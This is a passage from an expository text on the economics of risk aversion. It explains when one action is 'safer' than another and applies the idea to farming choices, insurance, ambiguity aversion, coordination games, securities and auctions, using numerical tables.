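Fewer fields are always safer than more. If a farmer would plant 4 fields given her belief, neither she nor any more risk-averse farmer who shares that belief has a reason to plant more. This resembles the old result about investors and a risky asset, but the merchant can reach this conclusion without knowing the belief.

Even when the payoffs of two actions both rise with the state, "safer than" may not rank them. Suppose a householder with 200 may lose 20, 80 or 160, and can choose between two insurance policies that each cost 10. One pays half of any loss. The other has a *deductible* of 20, which the householder bears, and pays the rest up to a limit of 50.

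| | Loss of 160 | Loss of 80 | Loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of any loss | 110 | 150 | 180 |
| Deductible and limit | 80 | 160 | 170 |

Both rows rise from left to right, but which row is higher changes twice. The policy that pays half is safer between losses of 160 and 80, and the other is safer between losses of 80 and 20. Pease and Whitmeyer note that two policies of these types may rank either way or not at all, depending on their terms.

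### "Totally safer" and "partially safer"

Pease and Whitmeyer also suggest two stricter relations for problems without a natural order of states. They start from a *partial order*, which may leave some pairs unranked. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a complete one, so they fix a complete order of the states and another of the actions.

Action *a* is then *totally safer* than *b* if three conditions hold: both actions pay more in better states, *b* pays more than *a* in every state better than one where it already does, and *a* is safer than *b*. If neither action dominates the other, the proof for monotone problems shows that the third condition follows from the first two. Action *a* is *partially safer* than *b* if the original partial order of actions also ranks the two. For example, that order might rank two amounts of the same fertiliser but not fertiliser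 against irrigation.

These relations leave more pairs unranked, and their results depend on the order of states one fixes. After the government's subsidy for dry and normal years, high-yield seed was safer than hardy seed. If the fixed order still runs from dry to wet, hardy seed's payoffs of 140, 150 and 60 do not rise throughout, so neither seed is totally safer. Of the three actions above, *x* pays most in state 1, *y* in state 2 and *z* in state 3, and no order of the states makes the payoffs of any two of them rise together. These relations therefore avoid the broken chain only by leaving both of its pairs unranked.

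Pease and Whitmeyer state that the stricter relations are transitive. Their conditions on neighbouring pairs do not guarantee that, as a new set of actions shows:

| | State 1 (worst) | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| *Q* | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *R* | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

In all three rows, payoffs never fall from the worst state to the best. *P* has a higher payoff than *Q* only in the worst state, and *Q* has a higher payoff than *R* in every state but the best, so *P* is totally safer than *Q* and *Q* is totally safer than *R*. But the higher payoff switches between *P* and *R* three times. In states 2 and 3, *R* yields 40 in both while *P* yields 30 or 45, so *P* cannot be safer than *R*. No two actions tie in any state, so ties are not the only way transitivity can fail. The relations are transitive if the conditions hold for every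 pair of actions on the list, as they do by definition in a monotone problem.

### An action that only the cautious choose

A list of three actions raises an issue that pairwise comparison misses:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 100 | 0 |
| Second bet | 0 | 100 |
| Sure payment | 45 | 45 |

Neither bet dominates the sure payment, but a risk-neutral person never takes the sure payment, because the bet on the state she thinks likelier averages at least 50. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets averages 50 in each state. Such a random choice between actions is a *mixture*, and this one dominates the sure payment for anyone who is risk neutral.

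With square-root utility, the coin toss is worth 5 in each state and the sure payment about 6.71. Each bet is worth 10 times the probability of its state, so the sure payment is now a best action when the probability of state 1 is between 0.33 and 0.67. If the square-root chooser thought the states equally likely, she would take a sure payment as low as 25, and a more risk-averse chooser would take less.

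All this assumes that she cannot split her stake. If she could put half on each bet, she would get 50 for certain, which is better than 45 whatever her attitude to risk.

*The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) and *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) show that greater risk aversion never stops an action from being best at some belief. The second paper calls an action *justifiable* if it is best at some belief. By a lemma of Abraham Wald and David Pearce, an action is justifiable exactly when no mixture of actions dominates it by being strictly better in every state. One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture is strictly better than an action in every state, then at each belief the mixture is better, and so is at least one of the actions in it.

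Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, give a short argument that becoming more risk averse cannot make a justifiable action unjustifiable. Suppose action *x* is unjustifiable after a person becomes more risk averse, so some mixture is better than *x* in every state. Within any one state, *x* pays a sure amount and the mixture is a gamble. If she prefers the gamble now, then by Yaari's definition she also preferred it when she was less risk averse. The same mixture was therefore already better than *x* in every state, so *x* was already unjustifiable.

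Because the argument treats each state separately, her risk aversion can increase by a different amount in each one. The "safer than" theorem does not allow this, since it compares utility in a wet year with utility in a dry one. Curello and colleagues also show that, apart from degenerate cases in which some payoffs cease to matter, a change is guaranteed to keep every undominated action undominated, whatever the list of actions, only if it applies an increasing concave function to the payoffs in each state. Insurance that pays everyone the average across states does not meet this condition. Suppose one action pays 100 in the first state and 0 in the second, while another pays 0 and 40. Each is best under some belief. With full insurance at even odds, they pay a sure 50 and a sure 20, so nobody chooses the second.

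Concavity is unnecessary if actions are compared only with other single actions and not with mixtures, because any increasing function keeps the payoffs in each state in the same order.

Staying justifiable is a weaker property than being safer, because the beliefs that justify an action can move. The mixed seed lies between hardy and high-yield seed. If normal years never happen, the chances of a wet year at which it is the best of the three are:

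| Utility function | Chance of a wet year |
|---|---|
| Money itself | None |
| Square root | None |
| Logarithm | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | 0.971 to 0.998 |

A farmer with logarithmic utility who puts 0.73 on a wet year sows the mixed seed. With the last utility function and the same belief, she sows hardy seed. The mixed seed is still best at some beliefs, but none of them justified it before. The sure payment of 45 is safer than both bets, so every belief that justified it before still does. The set of beliefs at which it beats each bet grows, and so does the set at which it beats both.

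Curello and colleagues also conclude that a hidden fallback can never explain a choice that a mixture dominates, because a fallback makes a person act less risk averse. An observer who sees someone take the sure 45 should therefore infer that she dislikes risk, not that she has another source of income. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends the 2016 results to sequences of choices. If no beliefs can explain a sequence for one person, none can explain it for anyone less risk averse.

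### Making an action more attractive than a rival

Besides ranking seeds, the merchant can blend hardy seed equally with its rival, high-yield seed, and keep every risk-averse customer who preferred hardy seed. If a risk-averse customer likes hardy seed at least as much as high-yield seed, she also likes a coin toss between them at least as much as high-yield seed. Replacing the coin toss in each kind of year with its average payoff gives the equal blend, which pays 25, 50 and 80. This removes the coin's risk and keeps the average, so she likes the blend at least as much as the coin toss, and therefore at least as much as high-yield seed.

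The blend appeals more to cautious people, which is surprising because its payoffs are more spread out than hardy seed's. Pease and Whitmeyer (2024) explain this in *How to Make an Action Better*, an early draft, by looking at the belief where the choice is close. A risk-neutral farmer is indifferent between the original seeds when a wet year has probability 0.43, and there hardy seed and the blend both average 48.6. The square-root farmer is indifferent at 0.58, because hardy seed is the safer of the two. At that belief a wet year is likelier, and the blend pays more than hardy seed in wet years, so it averages 57.1 against hardy seed's 51.7, which is enough to outweigh the added spread.

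Suppose the merchant knows only that her customers prefer more money to less. A farmer who enjoys risk might value money at its square. She would choose hardy seed over high-yield seed at wet-to-dry odds up to 0.23, but would choose the blend over high-yield seed only up to 0.15. At odds of 0.2, the merchant would lose her by replacing the hardy seed with the blend. Making the seed's payoffs less spread out would keep her but risk losing the cautious customers. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that the only changes sure to keep every customer are those where the new action dominates either the old action or the rival.

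Spreading payoffs is useful only when the rival is riskier. If the rival is safer, the new action's payoffs have to be brought closer together instead. Pease and Whitmeyer consider a smoker deciding whether to try to quit. Not trying has a certain payoff of 0, while trying has a payoff above 0 if it succeeds and below 0 if it fails. A programme that fines people who relapse and rewards those who succeed may attract confident smokers, but it can put off more cautious ones who would have tried without it. To be sure of losing none of them, the programme must not make failure any worse, and without outside money it has to fund any relief for those who fail by reducing the reward for success.

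It is harder to improve an action against several rivals at once. The merchant's mixed seed, which pays 25 in a dry year and 75 in a wet one, has a neighbour on each side. Any blend of mixed and hardy seed pays at least 25 in a dry year, and any blend of mixed and high-yield seed pays at least 75 in a wet one. A new seed that matches one blend of each kind must therefore pay at least as much as the mixed seed in both years. The 2024 draft shows that, with two states, a change to any action in the middle of a list is certain to help only if the new version dominates the old one. An action at either end needs to improve only against its nearest neighbour.

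The later version of the work gives a condition for many states. For each rival, the new action must dominate a blend of the old action and that rival. This condition applies only when the same rivals are worth considering for every risk-averse person. The table with the sure 45 doesn't qualify, because the sure payment is worth considering for the square-root chooser but not for the risk-neutral one.

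A change may also affect every action at once. In *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, Whitmeyer (2025) asks which changes to the payoffs in a monotone problem always lead risk-averse people to choose a lower action. Suppose the farmer's other income falls by 5 in a dry year and rises by 5 in a wet one. Hardy seed then leaves her with 35 or 65, and high-yield seed with 5 or 105. The odds limit for hardy seed is still 0.75 if she is risk neutral, but it rises from 1.40 to 1.68 with square-root utility and from 2.71 to 4.06 with logarithmic utility. If she is risk averse in either of these ways, she therefore chooses hardy seed over a wider range of odds, even though the extra risk comes with both seeds.

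Whitmeyer proves that making every pair of actions steeper in roughly this way is enough to lower the choice from a longer list. He also proves that a slightly weaker condition is necessary. For each pair of states, among the actions that no other action dominates there, all but the lowest must pay no more than before in the worse state, and all but the highest must pay no less than before in the better one. The two conditions differ because of middle actions like the mixed seed, which are worth choosing only for people who are risk-averse enough.

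## What the ranking predicts when beliefs are unknown, changing or strategic

The "safer than" ranking does not depend on beliefs, so it still applies when the farmer's belief changes, when she has several beliefs, or when her belief depends on what other people will do. *Safety, in Numbers* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2024) applies the ranking to investments, securities and games, and the 2026 version also covers learning, ambiguity and insurance.

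### A forecast before sowing

Suppose the farmer thinks dry and wet years equally likely and rules out normal ones. Before sowing she hears a forecast, which leaves her with one of three beliefs:

| Forecast | How often she hears it | Chance of a wet year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| Unclear | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Wet | 1/4 | 0.8 |

The last column averages 0.5, her belief before the forecast, as it must if she updates correctly. A risk-neutral farmer sows hardy seed when the chance of a wet year is at most 0.43, so she sows it only after a dry forecast, in a quarter of years. The limit is 0.58 for a farmer with square-root utility and 0.73 for one with logarithmic utility. Both sow hardy seed after a dry or an unclear forecast, in three-quarters of years.

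Pease and Whitmeyer prove that the same holds for every possible forecast. If *a* is safer than *b*, a more risk-averse person chooses *a* at least as often as a less risk-averse one, provided that both start with the same belief, receive the same information and break ties in the same way. At each belief the forecast might produce, the more risk-averse person takes *a* whenever the other does, and averaging over those beliefs gives the result. The two may choose *a* equally often, because with a perfect forecast everyone would sow hardy seed in exactly the dry years.

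The converse is also a theorem. If *a* is not safer, some source of information makes a more risk-averse person choose it less often. After the fungus cut hardy seed's wet-year payoff to 5, the risk-neutral farmer sowed hardy seed at wet-to-dry odds of 0.25, while the farmer whose utility function bends at 10 did not. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a forecaster predicts "probably dry" before every dry year and one wet year in four, and correctly announces the other wet years. After "probably dry", the wet-to-dry odds are 0.25. The risk-neutral farmer therefore sows hardy seed in 62.5% of years, and the more risk-averse one never does.

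These results assume that people's information is fixed. When people choose what to find out, improving an option can make them choose it less often. For example, a risk-neutral investor may back a mine or keep her money. The mine holds copper with probability 0.5, gold with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Backing it gains 10 if there is copper and 20 if there is gold, and loses 100 if there is neither. She has time to test for only one metal. The copper test is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her and the gold test 0.1 × 20 = 2, so she tests for copper and backs the mine half the time. If the gain from gold rises to 100, the gold test is worth 10. She then tests for gold and backs the mine one time in ten, although the new mine dominates the old one.

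Pease and Whitmeyer study this problem for people who can buy any kind of information. With two states, a changed action is guaranteed to be chosen at least as often as before if and only if it dominates the old version or the rival action. With three or more states, dominating the old version is not enough.

### A farmer with several beliefs

Pease and Whitmeyer prove that if a farmer follows Bewley's rule, and so prefers an action only when every belief in her set favours it, any preference she has for the safer of two actions will remain however much more risk averse she becomes. This follows directly from the definition of "safer". Greater risk aversion can only add to the beliefs that favour the safer action, so if every belief in her set favoured it before, every one still does.

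The thresholds of 0.75, 1.40 and 2.71 show how this works for the original seeds:

| Wet-to-dry odds she considers possible | Risk neutral | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | No preference | Hardy | Hardy |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | High-yield | Hardy | Hardy |
| 1 to 2 | High-yield | No preference | Hardy |

As risk aversion increases, a preference for high-yield seed can change to no preference or to a preference for hardy seed, but it never changes in the other direction.

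Under Bewley's inertia assumption, what the farmer sows may still depend on her plans. In the last row, if two farmers have square-root utility and the same beliefs, but one had planned to sow high-yield seed and the other hardy seed, each will sow what she had planned. Bewley acknowledges that his theory cannot predict decisions from preferences alone, and the safety ranking doesn't change this.

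### Doubt about which probabilities are right

Another approach lets the farmer have a complete ranking of actions but dislike *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. In Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), the chooser lists the probability distributions she thinks might be right and gives each one a weight. She calculates an action's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function ψ to each result, and averages the results using the weights. If ψ is concave, she is averse to ambiguity. If ψ is a straight line, she behaves like an ordinary expected-utility chooser.

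This explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose a person thinks the 60 are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, a bet on red has an expected utility of 1/3 in both cases, while a bet on black has 2/3 or 0. When ψ is the square root, the average of ψ over the two cases is 0.58 for red and 0.41 for black, so she prefers red. The average is 0.82 for "black or yellow" and 0.79 for "red or yellow", so she prefers "black or yellow".

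The safety test also applies to this model, with probability distributions in place of states. Suppose the farmer is risk neutral about known probabilities but is unsure which of two forecasters to believe. The first gives dry, normal and wet years probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Average payoff | If the first is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|
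| Hardy seed | 46 | 54 |
| High-yield seed | 36 | 72 |

Both of hardy seed's averages lie between those of high-yield seed, so more ambiguity aversion can only favour hardy seed. With no ambiguity aversion, the farmer sows hardy seed if the odds that the second forecaster is right rather than the first are at most 0.56. The limit rises to 0.69 when ψ is the square root and to 0.85 when it is the logarithm. Pease and Whitmeyer prove the general result by applying their main theorem to expected utilities instead of payoffs.

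However, the seed that is safer when we compare kinds of weather may not be the safer one when we compare forecasters. Suppose a normal year brings 200 whichever seed she sows. It is still a tie, so hardy seed is still safer state by state. Now let the first forecaster give probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and the second 0.2, 0 and 0.8:

| Average payoff | If the first is right | If the second is right |
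|---|---|---|
| Hardy seed | 168 | 56 |
| High-yield seed | 162 | 82 |

The averages for high-yield seed now lie between those for hardy seed. The odds limit for hardy seed falls from 0.23 to 0.15 when ψ changes from a straight line to the square root. The tied payoff matters because it makes the second forecast the unfavorable one, and high-yield seed does better under that forecast. Someone averse to ambiguity can violate Savage's P2, so tied payoffs can still affect her choice.

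The result does not carry over to maxmin expected utility, the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule that judges each action by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. In that model, a person becomes more ambiguity averse as her set grows. If the farmer considers only the first forecaster in the last table, she sows hardy seed, which averages 168 against 162 for high-yield seed. If she adds the second forecaster, the lowest average is 56 for hardy seed and 82 for high-yield seed, so she switches to high-yield. The added belief is especially bad for hardy seed, even though that seed is safer state by state. A sure payment avoids this problem because it has the same expected utility at every belief.

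In an April 2003 draft of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues raise a further difficulty with comparing people by the size of their sets. One person's set may be larger because she dislikes ambiguity more or because she has less information, and the model does not distinguish the two. In the smooth model, the distributions and their weights represent her beliefs and ψ represents her attitude to ambiguity, so an economist can change one and keep the other fixed.

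Even in the smooth model, more ambiguity aversion need not reduce demand for an uncertain asset. Gollier (2011), in *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices*, finds this for an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and an uncertain one. The safety test suggests why. One distribution might have high but erratic returns, which make a modest stake better than a large one. Another might have low but steady returns, which make the large stake better. She does better overall under the first distribution, so a modest stake doesn't protect her where she does badly, and more ambiguity aversion need not favour it.

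### Choosers who do not maximise expected utility

Pease and Whitmeyer also have a result for people who may not maximise expected utility, provided their preferences are transitive, depend only on the lottery that an action and a belief produce, and respect first-order stochastic dominance. Such a person is *strongly risk averse* if she likes a lottery at least as much as any lottery it second-order stochastically dominates. Action *a* is safer than action *b* exactly when every strongly risk-averse person prefers *a* at every belief where a risk-neutral person does.

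One direction uses the third lottery from the dominance version of the main theorem, hardy seed with a flat fee. A strongly risk-averse farmer likes hardy seed with the fee at least as much as high-yield seed, and she prefers hardy seed without the fee to hardy seed with it. By transitivity, she prefers hardy seed without the fee to high-yield seed.

Suppose a farmer scores a lottery by averaging its mean and its worst payoff. At probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, she scores hardy seed at 45 and high-yield seed at 31.5, so she sows hardy seed. If there is also a 10% chance of a hailstorm that leaves her with 5 whichever seed she sows, the scores become 25.25 and 26.6, and she switches to high-yield seed. Adding a state in which both seeds pay the same has changed her choice, which could not happen under expected utility. Her behaviour is consistent with the theorem because a risk-neutral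 farmer prefers high-yield seed with or without the hail, and the theorem compares strongly risk-averse people only with risk-neutral ones.

Every risk-averse customer who prefers hardy seed to high-yield seed also prefers the merchant's equal blend of the two to high-yield seed. Pease and Whitmeyer show that the same is true for any way of scoring actions that rises with the payoffs and is concave, meaning that a blend never scores below the average of its parts. One example is the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, which scores an action by its lowest average payoff across the possible probabilities. If a normal year has probability 0.4 and a dry year between 0.3 and 0.4, the lowest averages are 48 for hardy seed, 46 for the blend and 44 for high-yield seed.

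### Games where other people are the uncertainty

Two players must each choose A or B without knowing what the other will do. Each entry is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the game is the same from the other side:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 16 | 0 |
| Choose B | 7 | 8 |

The states are now the other player's choices. Both players choosing A is a *Nash equilibrium*, as is both choosing B, because neither player gains by changing only her own choice. An equilibrium is *risk dominant* if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that in games like this one, if each player sees the payoffs with a small error, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains as the error shrinks.

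B is the safer action because its payoffs, 7 and 8, lie between A's payoffs of 0 and 16. If the other player is equally likely to choose either action, A has an average payoff of 8 and B 7.5, so A is risk dominant for risk-neutral players. For players with square-root utility, A's expected utility is 2 and B's is about 2.74, so B is risk dominant. A risk-neutral player chooses A if she thinks the other player will choose A with a probability of at least 0.47, while a player with square-root utility needs a probability of at least 0.68.

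Pease and Whitmeyer observe that such a reversal is impossible when the risk-dominant action is also the safer one. If the payoff of 16 were 14, A would average 7, and B would be risk dominant for risk-neutral players. B would still be safer, so it would also be risk dominant for all more risk-averse players. In a coordination game like this one, the action that is risk dominant for risk-neutral players is also the safer one exactly when the other equilibrium pays at least as much. An equilibrium that is both risk dominant and better paid, such as both choosing A in the original game, is therefore not guaranteed to stay risk dominant when players are more risk averse.

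Safety is sufficient to prevent a reversal but not necessary. Suppose A pays 5 against A and 3 against B, while B pays 1 against A and 4 against B. A is not safer, but at even odds anyone who prefers more money still chooses it, because the payoffs against A span 1 to 5, which contains the 3 to 4 spanned by the payoffs against B. Pease and Whitmeyer also suggest, but do not prove, that Carlsson and van Damme's result might extend to players who are unsure of each other's attitudes to risk as well as of the payoffs.

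Whistleblowing is a game where risk aversion helps everyone. Five colleagues know about a fraud. If at least one reports it, each of them gets 100, but anyone who reports loses 20. If nobody does, they all get 0. Reporting gives a certain 80, while staying silent gives 100 or 0, so reporting is safer.

In equilibrium each colleague reports with the same probability, which makes the others indifferent between reporting and staying silent. For risk-neutral colleagues, the chance that all four others stay silent must be 0.2, so each reports with probability 0.33. With square-root utility that chance is 0.106 and each reports with probability 0.43, which lowers the risk that nobody reports from 13% to 6%.

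The general theorem covers games in which a player's payoff depends on how many others contribute. If contributing is the safer choice, the highest probability of contributing across symmetric equilibria cannot fall when everyone becomes more risk averse. A ranking that held only for one fixed belief would not be enough for this result, because each player's belief about the others changes when the others' behaviour does.

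The theorem also covers a vote on a proposal that is worth 100 to everyone if it passes and 50 if it fails, where only those who voted yes must pay 20 to carry it out. If one person's vote decides the result, she gets 80 by voting yes and 50 by voting no. If the proposal would pass anyway, she gets 80 by voting yes and 100 by voting no. If it fails either way, she gets 50 with either vote. Voting yes is therefore safer. These conclusions depend on the costs being certain. If a whistleblower might lose her job and end up with less than 0, reporting would no longer be safer.

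### Securities, insurance and hedging

A firm that wants to raise money can promise investors different shares of its future cash flow. *Debt* promises a fixed sum, or all the cash if there is less than that. *Equity* gives a constant fraction. A *call option* gives whatever the cash flow exceeds a set amount, the strike price. For example:

| Cash flow | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
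| Half the equity | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Call option, strike price 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The security in each row is safer than those below it. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that debt is safer than any other security, and that any security is safer than a call option, when neither dominates the other. They make the usual assumptions that neither the investor's payoff nor the firm's falls as the cash flow rises, and that the investor receives between zero and the whole cash flow.

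The proof uses the shapes of the contracts. Debt pays out all the cash up to the promised sum, so no other security can pay more there. Beyond that sum, debt's payoff is constant and other securities' payoffs never fall as cash rises, so once another security pays more than debt, it does so at every higher level of cash. A call option pays nothing up to its strike price and then pays out every extra unit of cash, so once it pays more than another security, it continues to do so as cash rises. In both cases the two payoffs cross once, as in a monotone decision problem. The firm can use this ranking without knowing what investors expect, but the ranking does not determine the price they would pay.

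Insurance policies have no fixed order. A householder with 200 may lose 160, 80 or 20, and can buy one of these policies for 10:

| Wealth afterwards | Loss of 160 | Loss of 80 | Loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of any loss | 110 | 150 | 180 |
| Deductible of 20, limit of 140 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| No deductible, limit of 50 | 80 | 160 | 190 |

The policy with the deductible of 20 guarantees her 170, so it is safer than the one that pays half. The policy that pays half is safer than the one with no deductible, which protects her less against the largest loss. Neither the policy that pays half nor the one with a deductible of 20 and a limit of 50, from the earlier comparison, is safer than the other.

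An asset's safety also depends on what its buyer already owns. By itself, a sure payment of 10 is safer than a drought bond that pays 30 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. But a farmer who has sown high-yield seed, and expects it to earn 10 in a dry year and 100 in a wet one, would end up with 20 or 110 if she took the cash and 40 or 100 if she took the bond. Both of the bond totals lie between the two cash totals, so the bond is the better hedge for her.

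Her other wealth may vary within a state, for instance if the price of grain is uncertain even in a wet year. Comparing single payoffs is then not enough. For each pair of states in which different assets pay more, Pease and Whitmeyer find the belief on those two states at which both assets have the same average payoff. Asset *a* hedges better than *b* exactly when, at each such belief, total wealth with *a* second-order dominates total wealth with *b*. Their test does not require the asset's payoff to be independent of the buyer's other wealth, as earlier work did.

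### Higher and lower bids

In a *first-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder, who gets nothing if she loses:

| Highest rival bid | Below 40 | Between 40 and 60 | Above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Bid 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The higher bid is safer because its payoff of 40 lies between the lower bid's payoffs of 0 and 60. A risk-neutral bidder prefers it if the highest rival bid is at most twice as likely to be below 40 as between 40 and 60. With square-root utility, the limit rises to about 4.5 times.

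When the item's value is uncertain, *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* gives two conditions that together make the higher bid safer. The first is that the worst result of winning with the higher bid is at least as good as the best result of losing. The second is that in every state where the lower bid is better, winning with it pays at least as much as winning with the higher bid does in any state where the higher bid is better. Both conditions hold if the bidder knows the item's value and what she gets if she loses. The first fails if the higher bid is 60 and the item might be worth only 50, because she could then lose 10 by winning.

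In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid. A bidder's choice between two bids therefore matters only when the highest rival bid falls between them or equals one of them, in which case the higher bid wins and the lower one loses. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that if the bidder knows what she gets from losing, the lower bid is safer, because it replaces a gamble on the item's value with a sure amount. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. A risk-neutral bidder would pay up to 60 for it, but one with savings of 100 and square-root utility would pay only up to 56. If the value were certain, bidding that amount would dominate every other bid, whatever her attitude to risk.

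All this holds a bidder's beliefs about her rivals fixed, but in equilibrium the rivals' bids change too. Separate theorems cover this case under stronger assumptions. All bidders share one utility function, their private information follows a symmetric distribution, and they use the same bidding rule, which rises smoothly with the value they place on the item. The first-price theorem also assumes that each bidder knows her value, and that a bidder with the lowest possible value bids the same before and after everyone becomes more risk averse. Under these assumptions, every bidder bids at least as much after the change as before. For example, with two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, risk-neutral bidders bid half their value and bidders with square-root utility bid two thirds.

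According to the second-price theorem, greater risk aversion never raises any bid when people are uncertain of the item's value as they bid. The same is true in *uniform-price* auctions, where several identical items go to the highest bidders, who all pay the highest losing bid.

Laboratory experiments have long found that people in first-price auctions bid more than risk-neutral bidders would. Pease and Whitmeyer also cite a 2015 experiment by Kocher and colleagues as evidence that uncertainty about an item's value makes people bid more cautiously. Both findings fit the predictions, but neither tests the ranking itself. Outside the laboratory, bids alone usually cannot show whether a high bidder values the item more or dislikes risk more. A direct test would measure people's risk aversion separately, offer them pairs of actions like the two seeds without stating any probabilities, and check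 whether the more risk-averse people choose the safer action more often. No published experiment seems to have done this.
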